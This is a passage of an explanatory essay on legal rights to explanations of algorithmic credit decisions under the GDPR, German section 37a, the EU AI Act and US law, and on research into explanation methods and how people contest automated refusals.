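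The ruling largely settles the 2017 dispute. Wachter and colleagues were correct that a recital can't create a right, but the court found a right to an explanation of the individual decision in the binding text of Article 15(1)(h).

The agency's remaining defence was secrecy. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. For example, a judge might let the lender withhold the exact weight of a debt but require it to say that the debt mattered most and that she would have got the loan without it.

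This arrangement lets someone independent see the real method and compare it with the explanation. But the person affected has to start a dispute first, which few people would do over €10 a month.

A short formula is hard to keep secret anyway. If four applicants with sufficiently different files learned their exact scores and knew which facts the lender adds up, they could use school algebra to find all four numbers in its formula (200, 10, −80 and 5). A model with hundreds of inputs is easier to keep secret, but it is also the kind of model people most need explained.

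### Waiting for a refusal

In June, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled that people are not entitled to learn how a credit score works merely because a company might have based a decision about them on it. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit bureau for information about it. A lower court upheld an order to provide the information, because such scores were a decisive factor in how companies treated their customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because nobody had established that the company had based any particular decision about him on the score.

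Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already told the four claimants what data it stored about them and which scores it had sent out over the previous twelve months. Its tables gave each score, a rating, the probability that the person would pay, and the risk associated with each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores from the data. A higher regional court in Dresden had largely agreed with them in October 2025.

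SCHUFA won all four appeals. The federal court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA therefore doesn't have to disclose anything more for now.

The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. In 2014 the same court had treated SCHUFA's weights as a trade secret. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court now holds that if a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. SCHUFA can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. An explanation of the weighing would make the tables more useful, because a person who reads that her payment history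 is a high risk and her long credit history a low one still has to guess which mattered more.

The Dresden court must now check whether each score was decisive. The claimants must also rewrite two of their requests, which the federal court found too vague. They may never get an explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers. Rijo reports that the judges doubted whether the GDPR's right covers this score. No company sees it, so it is hard to argue that it was decisive in any company's decision.

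The judgments do make it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A refused customer can't see a bank's internal procedures, and the federal court named six regional courts that had demanded too much proof from such customers. In the critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) calls the new approach the "lightning and thunder" rule. If SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank refuses the contract immediately afterwards, the court presumes that the score was the reason, and SCHUFA must show otherwise.

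Hubrig still thinks the judgments set a dangerous course, because people can see how their score was calculated only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. In her view, the court has reduced a right meant to give people control over their data to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) gives the judges some support, since it refers to the decisions described in Article 22. But the GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a duty to provide it in others. The narrow reading is hardest on people who want to plan. Someone who intends to look for a flat next spring can't find out what is lowering her score until a landlord rejects her.

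### The rules of November 2026

Two newer sets of rules partly fill these gaps. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most ordinary consumer loans, and countries must apply it from 20 November 2026, according to a summary by the Austrian Parliament. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review.

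The directive gives the applicant a right to an explanation if the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so she would keep that right even if the loan officer had carefully considered her file and made the decision himself. The lender must provide the explanation and can't send her to the credit bureau instead, though it may need the bureau's help to answer her.

Germany used the same occasion to regulate scoring. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) adds a section 37a to the country's data protection act, also from 20 November. It permits certain scores that Article 22 would otherwise forbid, namely those that predict people's behaviour for decisions about contracts and those that credit bureaus use to predict whether people can and will pay. In return, anyone who produces such a score must tell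 the person on request, in clear and simple language:

- which of her data and which criteria went into it;
- how the categories and individual criteria that affected it most weigh against each other;
- how much this particular score means;
- which scores exist about her and who received them.

The producer must keep the necessary information for a year. If the applicant was refused in March and complained in October, the producer would still need to have it.

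Nothing in this list depends on a refusal, and section 37a as worded lets a person ask about her score before she applies for anything. For credit scores, this answers much of Hubrig's complaint. The section may well cover the base score too, because the provision on credit bureaus doesn't mention a contract. The October judgments will matter more for automated decisions that the section doesn't cover, such as an agency's decision to stop someone's benefits.

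Section 37a also limits what will need to be explained, because it bars scores from using a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health records. The data types in the SCHUFA cases included dates of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person had used, though SCHUFA has been moving to a redesigned score since the spring. Bureaus may count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions. A disputed phone bill, for example, can count if a court has confirmed it, but usually not if the only evidence is two reminders from the phone company. Banning an unfair criterion may protect people better than giving them a right to an explanation, since explaining the criterion doesn't make it fair.

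### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

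Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a program ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter rejects the lowest 250, a rejected applicant can ask what part the ranking played, whereas the employer could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because the recruiter made the decision. Article 86 adds less for the refused borrower, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive now provides much of it.

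Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the proposal doesn't change its date. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it is hard to use before the classification rules apply. A deployer could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then, and a rejected applicant could reply that the Act already lists the high-risk uses. A court will probably have to decide between these arguments.

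### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application either to state the specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The regulation that implements the act requires the principal reasons and rules out the answer that the applicant failed to reach the required score, so "You scored 430 and needed 500" would be illegal as the whole explanation.

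The duty applies equally whether a formula, a black box or a bank manager made the decision, so nobody has to argue about whether it was automated. But it requires much less detail than the European rules. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The refused applicant's letter could simply say "unpaid debts", which wouldn't explain how the score works but would alert her that something was wrong if she had no debts.

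The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, addressed AI in a 2022 circular. It said that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse, and that they shouldn't use an algorithm for credit decisions if they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real reason was something else, such as where a customer shops.

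The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and the regulation did not change, so a lender that gives no reasons because its model is a black box would still seem to be breaking them. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how specific a reason has to be, which makes it easier for them to give vague ones.

No general federal law gives the same right to people rejected by an algorithm for a job or a flat. Some states are trying to create one. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces an AI law the state passed in 2024 and then postponed, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. After an unfavourable decision, organisations must tell people what part an automated system played.

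| Rule | Who must explain | When | What the refused applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | whoever made the automated decision, possibly the credit bureau | on request, after a decision that rests on software | which data counted and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive | the lender | on request, if automated processing played a part | how the lender assessed her |
| German section 37a | whoever produced the score | on request | the main criteria and their relative weight |
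| AI Act, Article 86 | the deployer | on request, after a seriously harmful decision | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | the lender | after a refusal | the principal reasons |

A lender in Germany could in principle have to give a loan applicant several overlapping explanations for one refusal. A single letter might meet most of these requirements if it stated the facts in the applicant's file, how each affected the decision, the threshold for approval, and whether the loan officer had considered anything else.

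### Whether the technical methods are good enough

A lender that uses a black-box model needs an explanation tool to find out how each fact affected a decision. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which tools suit which legal duties. They chose ten methods that work on any model and were cited by at least ten of 30 survey papers. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and sparsity (the explanation mentions only a few facts).

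One of the researchers, a legal expert, then decided which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, an explanation must include only facts that influenced the output and leave out none that did. It must also be stable and short, and to some extent hard to manipulate. It doesn't have to cover the model's whole rationale. The score for each group of properties is a weighted average:

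w = Σ λₛ × score(s) / Σ λₛ

Here s is a property, score(s) is its rating divided by 5, and λₛ is 1 if the law requires the property and 0.5 if it requires it partially. For example, DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, gets 1 out of 5 for stability, which is required, and 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which is partially required. Its robustness is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4. The overall score is the plain average of the three groups. For four of the ten methods, the calculation gives these results under Article 86:

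| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, and small changes to the legal weights don't alter the ranking. The ratings are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised every one after reading the literature, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Some ratings are also debatable. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, but Slack and colleagues managed to hide a model's discrimination from it. Its perfect score for faithfulness applies to exact Shapley values, which software usually has to estimate.

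DiCE's low stability score is a more practical concern, because the CJEU recommended counterfactual explanations like the ones it produces. The program can return a different counterfactual each time it runs. Each may be true, but two people with identical files could get different letters, one about a debt and the other about income. A lender could avoid this by deciding in advance which facts to mention first.

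No method in the comparison can supply everything Article 86 requires. SHAP can divide a score among its inputs, but it doesn't show the threshold or whether the loan officer read the file before refusing the loan. The lender has to add that information from its own records.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined a wider range of European and German law, including the GDPR, product safety and liability, and the duty of company directors to check the advice they rely on. They found that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The methods fell furthest short on correctness and on estimating how confident a reader can be in an explanation. Both matter under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. A lender that uses LIME to explain a black-box model may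 be unable to say whether the explanation describes what the model did in a particular applicant's case, or how likely the explanation is to be wrong.

Sovrano and colleagues left out models that people can read directly, since these don't need a separate tool to explain them. A lender that decides by a short formula can meet the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" by describing the formula in words. The rulings don't oblige lenders to choose such a model, but they make a black box harder to defend.

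## Can an explanation help someone overturn a wrong decision?

A lender can truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan without the unpaid debt on her record. If the debt is hers, she can pay it off and apply again. But if it belongs to someone else with the same name, she needs the lender to reverse its decision, and the explanation doesn't help her prove the mistake.

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanation. Justification defends the use of a model for everyone it will affect, for example with evidence that it is reliable and fair. Recourse shows a person what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestability gives her information she can use to demand that the organisation revoke a decision it has already made.

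The lender has good reason to offer recourse, meaning advice on how to succeed next time, because an applicant who follows it may become a profitable customer. It has less reason to help her contest a refusal, since she might find a mistake that costs it money. Huang and Grote therefore treat recourse as cooperative and contestability as adversarial. The two also require different facts. Advice about her next application should cover things she can change, such as her debts, whereas a complaint about discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her age or race. A program that searches only for changes she could make won't reveal that she would have got the loan if her age had been different.

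Evidence can be strong enough to make an organisation review a decision but not reverse it. Huang and Grote define contestability by the standard for review, so a serious possibility of error is enough.

### Three ways for a decision to be correct

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, apply the higher standard. They look for evidence that, by an organisation's own principles, should make it reverse a decision. An applicant with such evidence doesn't have to convince the lender to take more risks or to care about something new.

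The framework compares the lender's decision with two decisions it might have made under better conditions. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The true facts about her are x, and the facts on file are x̃. The true probability that someone with facts x repays is p(x), the model's estimate of it is p̂, and the lender's threshold is τ.

- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if y = 1.
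- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, which could itself be criticized. "Epistemically" refers to what the lender could have known from the kinds of facts it collects.

All three can differ. Suppose the lender wants borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Because of the namesake's debt, its model estimates the applicant's chance at 65%, so the lender refuses her. Her true chance is 85%, so the epistemically correct decision is to approve her. But if she would lose her job next year and default, the normatively correct decision is to refuse her, and the lender has avoided a loss by luck. She would still have a fair complaint, because nobody could have known about the job loss when the lender decided.

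### When an explanation looks absurd

Many researchers hope that people will contest decisions by noticing explanations that make no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine what it proves when an explanation conflicts with a person's intuition, even if the intuition is sound.

They pair each of three kinds of intuition with a tool that can show when a model violates it. Someone may believe that nearly identical people should get the same decision, and a counterfactual can show that they don't. She may believe that a higher income should never count against her, and LIME can show that it does in cases near hers. Or she may believe that certain facts are enough to earn approval. Anchors finds conditions under which a model almost always gives the same answer, so it can show that other facts about her are enough for a refusal.

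A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows that a refusal can be right even when the lender approves someone very similar. Suppose the lender knows only each person's savings index, a number between 0 and 1, and each person's true chance of repaying equals that index. The lender approves anyone with an estimated chance above 50%, but its model estimates twice the true chance for people with low savings. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 52% and is approved. The refused applicant can fairly complain that the lender treated two very similar people differently. But her true chance is only 20%, so the lender was right to refuse her and wrong to approve the other person.

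A conflict with LIME proves even less. Suppose that above 0.5 the same model's estimate falls as savings rise, from 100% at 0.5 to 0% at 1. LIME would correctly report that the model, absurdly, counts savings against someone with savings of 0.6. The model gives that person an 80% chance when the true figure is 60%. But both figures are above 50%, as they are for everyone with savings between 0.5 and 0.7, so the model makes the right decision about all of them.

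Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict using real data on 1,000 German credit applicants. Their model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly make someone a safer borrower. But the researchers had picked the most extreme case among all the refused applicants, and had let the model become so complex that it fitted chance patterns in its training data. The model was correct in 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%. This result is a good reason to stop using that model, but it doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid.

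Intuitions about which decisions are wrong can also be mistaken. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the older one can legally sign the contract. A very high income can come from irregular self-employment, which may make repayment less certain.

| What someone can show | What it means for the refused applicant | Evidence that can support it |
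|---|---|---|
| The decision is normatively wrong | she would have repaid | a relevant fact that the model ignored |
| The decision is epistemically wrong | her true facts warrant approval | a wrong entry in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Some nearby decision is wrong | the lender misjudged her or someone similar | a counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
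| Some nearby estimate is wrong | the model's percentage is off for her or someone similar | a LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues think only the evidence in the top two rows should reverse a decision. The rest can still be useful under Huang and Grote's lower standard. If asking for 38 more would have reversed a refusal, a loan officer should look at the file again.

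### Wrong facts and missing facts

A wrong entry in the applicant's file is the simplest ground for reversing a refusal. If the applicant proves the correct entry and the lender's model approves the corrected file, the lender can defend the refusal only by arguing that its model is unreliable, which would be hard to do while using the same model to refuse other applicants.

A correction overturns the refusal only if it raises her score enough. If the file lists six years with her bank and the true number is eight, correcting it raises her score only from 430 to 440. Suppose the file also lists her old salary, and she now earns €3,400 a month. Correcting the salary alone gives 490, which is still a refusal, but correcting both gives 200 + 340 − 80 + 40 = 500, which is an approval. She therefore needs to see her whole file and test several corrections together. Freiesleben and colleagues call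 this "what-if" access to the model.

A decision can also be wrong because the model never asked for a relevant fact. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating, and who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might show that she has €20,000 in savings, which the lender's formula ignores. The researchers appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which tells people to base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that decisions based on more facts are wrong no more often on average, provided that the lender weighs the facts perfectly. (This holds only if refusing a good borrower is as bad as approving a bad one. Otherwise, extra facts can increase the number of mistakes, though not their expected total cost.)

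The lender hasn't tested how much weight savings should get, so the applicant has to persuade an officer that hers matter enough. She will naturally mention her savings and leave out the loan from her brother, so the officer still won't have all the evidence. In the hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, people moved away from accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones, and a sympathetic officer could do the same. Extra evidence should probably count most when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person, which is when Freiesleben and colleagues say it is most needed.

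### When equally good models disagree

Suppose the lender's programmers find a second formula that is exactly as accurate on the old loans:

S = 200 + 10I − 40D + 10A

The alternative formula halves the penalty for a debt and doubles the points for each year with the bank. With the debt still on file, the refused applicant now scores 200 + 280 − 40 + 60 = 500 and gets the loan. She would have correctly learned from her letter that her debt took 80 points off her score, but not that a formula with a penalty of 40 fitted the evidence equally well.

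Researchers call a group of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give conflicting but believable accounts of the same crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases in which one model denies a loan that an equally accurate one would approve. It also reports that predictions vary most near the decision threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

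Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model, the disagreement gives the applicant a principled way to contest the refusal. They measure its strength by

θ = min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

Suppose three of ten equally good models approve her and seven refuse her. Three models are wrong if the correct decision is to refuse, and seven are wrong if it is to approve, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

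This bound is correct, but it describes the choice of a model, not the refusal. Once the lender has picked a model that refuses her, the refusal is either right or wrong, and the vote doesn't show which. The same 30% would apply to an applicant whom seven models approved and three refused, yet nobody would suggest taking away that person's loan. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the general point that disagreement shows that a prediction could have been different, not that it is wrong. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) mentions another possibility, that the case is fundamentally difficult.

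The lender can often learn more by checking whether similar borrowers repaid. Suppose its two formulas are equally accurate but disagree on 200 old loans, and each would have approved 100 that the other would have refused. Exactly one formula is right about each loan, so each must be right about 100 of them. This means the same number of borrowers repaid in both groups, but that number could be anything from 0 to 100. If 90 repaid in each group, people like the applicant repay more often than the 80% the lender requires, so it should approve her. If only 40 repaid in each, it should refuse her, and also refuse the disputed applicants whom its present formula approves. Two hundred loans is a small sample, and old loans may not represent today's applicants, but these records are better evidence than the formulas' disagreement alone.

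If one disagreeing model were enough to reverse a refusal, the outcome would also depend on how hard the lender had searched for one. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trained 500 decision trees on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. For about 48% of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. An exhaustive search that found more than two million trees raised the figure to 52%. The share of people with conflicting predictions also depends on which models count as equally good. The paper's experiments on US employment data included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. That is generous, since a lender would have reason to prefer the best model to one that made so many more mistakes.

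Frohnapfel and colleagues use the same measure as θ, which they call the "conflict ratio", but recommend a milder response. When the ratio is high, they say, the organisation should involve a person rather than rely on the system alone. Meding co-wrote both papers, and the two recommendations are compatible if disagreement leads to a review and the reviewer then decides whether to reverse the decision. But an officer who just rereads the score will probably confirm it, so a review will help only if he looks at something new, such as the applicant's savings or the repayment record of similar borrowers.

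Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, go further and propose always resolving disagreement between models in the person's favour. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they trained new models that were more accurate than the current tool and had more similar error rates across groups. Under their proposal, each prisoner would get the lowest risk that any of these models assigns. The usual alternatives are to average many models, which makes the result harder to interpret, or to choose at random, which people tend to dislike.

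The policy is easy to explain, and no prisoner can complain that another of the models would have given him a lower risk rating. But because it can only lower people's ratings, it misses at least as many future reoffenders as any one of the models would alone. Outside auditors had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many. The number of extra misses may be small in Catalonia, because Singh and Castillo found that their models agreed much more often than in the mathematical worst case. It would be larger where half the population gets conflicting predictions.

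Whether disagreement among good models should reverse a refusal depends partly on who a mistake would harm. A lender that wrongly approves a small loan loses some money, but can spread the loss across many customers. The borrower may also end up with a debt she can't repay. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a flat. For small loans, the lender could reasonably approve anyone whom a large share of its good models would approve. A parole board would need stronger evidence, because wrongly releasing someone could lead to a violent crime.

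### Letting people choose their own tests

Huang and Grote are more hopeful than Freiesleben and colleagues about counterfactuals, largely because they include discrimination among the grounds for contesting a decision. If a job applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, he can object that his race made a difference without proving that the model's prediction was inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside.

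A counterfactual may be only part of the case for overturning a decision. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his result and didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but someone else given the same counterfactual might have none.

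In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a generally accurate model doesn't fit an unusual person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his risk would be lower if he ate meat, which is reasonable because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps him only if he knows how iron, fatigue and thalassaemia are connected.

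Counterfactuals are least efficient at finding clerical errors. A bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below some figure would have been enough, and she knew hers was already lower, she would spot the mistake. But the bank may instead tell her, for example, that a larger deposit would have been enough. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

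They worry that an organisation will choose whichever true counterfactual is least useful to a complainant. They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and earlier disputes. A patient with a headache may know all his habits but not which of them matters, and a doctor helps by asking the right questions. A case worker could similarly suggest that Behm test the effect of the personality score.

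*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) develops a similar proposal in more detail. A rejected person could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The higher score wouldn't automatically get her the job, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

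Fifty tests may be too few to find some kinds of discrimination. A model might treat a woman or a Black applicant fairly but penalise a Black woman, so a thorough search has to change characteristics in combination. With k characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, so five characteristics need 31 tests and six need 63.

Allowing 50 tests may also fail to protect a trade secret. Four exact scores can reveal the lender's short formula, and 50 could reveal a similar one with 49 inputs, although Stewart thinks the limit would stop people from working out how a model behaves in general. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less to competitors, but also less to the applicant.

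Huang and Grote list other drawbacks. Test results might expose personal information about the people in the training data. Applicants could learn how to look creditworthy without becoming so, which is usually easier for wealthier people. Case workers need salaries. An organisation could also cheat by giving harmless answers when it detects a test, much as Slack and colleagues disguised models to fool LIME and SHAP. To deter this, Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for companies that treat tests differently from real applications.

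Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among cases that had ended, the people challenging the decision won 101 of 109 when they had access to evidence about the system, such as its inputs or patterns in its outputs, but only 1 of 11 when they had none. The quality of the explanation they received made no visible difference. With access to evidence, they won 94% of cases after a detailed explanation and 94% after no explanation. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

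These numbers are suggestive but can't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and judges may order more disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted people as having at least partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. That rule would tend to put strong cases in the group with access. The survey is still consistent with the loan example, in which the applicant would win by proving that the debt belongs to someone else, no matter how well the lender had explained its formula.

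### Justifying the decision instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that borrowers need justified decisions more than technical explanations. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to state the facts and the law and show how they support her ruling, not to describe what happened in her brain as she reached it. In Górski's view, tools such as SHAP and LIME give borrowers something closer to a description of how the decision was produced than to a justification for it.

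Górski compares a credit score to the testimony of an expert witness. A judge who relies on an expert still has to give reasons for the ruling, and can't just write that the expert decided. A bank that buys a score should likewise explain why the facts, the law and its own lending terms support a refusal. Górski reads the EU's new consumer credit rules as requiring this kind of explanation, since they mention the effects of automated processing as well as its logic. A borrower could dispute such an explanation without knowing any mathematics.

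The weakness of the proposal is that a good justification may have nothing to do with why the lender refused. Górski accepts that a language model could write "seemingly convincing" justifications, and suggests adding logical rules to make them more reliable. But suppose a black box refused the applicant because of her postcode. A language model could find the unpaid debt in her file and write a sensible letter giving it as the reason. She might then spend months proving that the debt isn't hers, and the black box could still refuse her because of her postcode.

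A judge's reasons are easier to check than a lender's, because a higher court can compare them with the evidence and the law. Even if the judge privately disliked the defendant, the ruling may stand if the stated reasons are sufficient. A lender's stated reasons are seldom enough to justify its decision. The lender has no rule against lending to people with one unpaid debt, and under its first formula, someone with the applicant's debt and six years at the bank but an income of €3,600 would score 510 and get the loan. To justify refusing the actual applicant, the lender has to explain how it weighs a debt against income, and that information comes from the formula.

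Huang and Grote attribute to Dishaw the similar view that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. Górski's proposal can meet this demand if, before sending the letter, the lender tests every reason by rerunning the model without it. The applicant wouldn't have to read the technical results, but she or her case worker should be able to repeat the test.

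## What counts as a sufficient explanation for a person without technical training?

The refused applicant can leave technical tests to a case worker, but the lender still has to write her a letter that she can use without help. It could send her the formula, a list of four reasons, a single reason or two pages on how credit scoring works, all of which could be accurate. Psychologists' long-running research on how people explain things to one another helps to show which would be enough.

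### Explanation as conversation

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller complained that most people who built explanation tools relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The research he reviewed suggested that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

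Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, but often doesn't name the alternative. The refused applicant could have several comparisons in mind.

| Her question | What she is comparing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | her score of 430 and the 500 she needed | the unpaid debt, since she would have scored 510 without it |
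| Why did my colleague, who has the same income and also one debt, get a loan? | her 430 and the colleague's 500 | the colleague has been with the bank for fourteen years longer |
| Why did you approve me two years ago? | her 430 and the 500 she scored then | the debt, which has appeared on her file since |

All three answers are true of the same refusal. A table of Shapley values that compares her with the lender's average applicant doesn't directly answer any of these questions, because she didn't ask about the average applicant. The lender could guess which comparison she means (the first is probably safest) or give her a way to ask.

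A full list of causes would include the 200 points everyone starts with, the managers' choice of threshold and the credit bureau's practice of matching people by name. When people explain things to each other, they pick one or two causes and tend to prefer those that were unusual or that somebody could have changed. This keeps an explanation short enough to use, but whoever picks the causes can leave out the one that matters most.

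Miller also reports that people find causes more convincing than probabilities. This is awkward for credit scoring, which relies on statistical patterns that the lender may be unable to explain.

Explanations are social because the person giving one adapts it to what the listener already knows and answers follow-up questions. If a loan officer mentioned a debt the applicant didn't have, she would say so immediately, and they could look into it together. If the lender sends a letter instead, she can have that conversation only if someone there is available to talk to her.

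These findings describe the explanations people offer and accept, which may differ from the ones they need, because a short, causal, friendly explanation can fully satisfy someone and still be wrong.

### Thinking that one understands

People are also poor judges of how well they understand an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote down, step by step, how some of these devices worked, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because many found they couldn't explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". People were less overconfident about facts, such as the names of capital cities, and about the plots of films.

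Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI in a 2021 paper, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of single predictions, laid out like a spreadsheet, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. Forty people took part in a supervised study and 107 in an online one. Participants felt they understood the model but became less confident once the researchers examined their understanding.

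A lender learns little by asking customers whether a letter explaining its decision was clear. In the hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, the charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better but didn't help them notice its mistakes. The lender would learn more by asking a question that the applicant has to use the letter to answer, such as what she would have to change to get the loan. If she can't answer, they both learn that the explanation didn't work.

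### What official guidance asks for

NIST proposed a general standard in its 2021 report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The people meant to use these reasons should be able to understand them, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The system should also operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output. This last principle could matter to a loan applicant who has just moved from abroad, whose file may not resemble any of the lender's past loans. An honest lender would state in its letter that its model isn't suited to such cases.

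NIST recognises that the second and third principles can conflict. The more closely an explanation follows a complicated model, the fewer people can understand it. For NIST, the right balance depends on the audience and the situation, so an organisation can follow the principles without knowing whether a particular letter is good enough.

The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, published practical guidance in 2020 called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It describes six types of explanation.

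| Type | What it covers | What the refused applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | the reasons for the decision | plan her next application |
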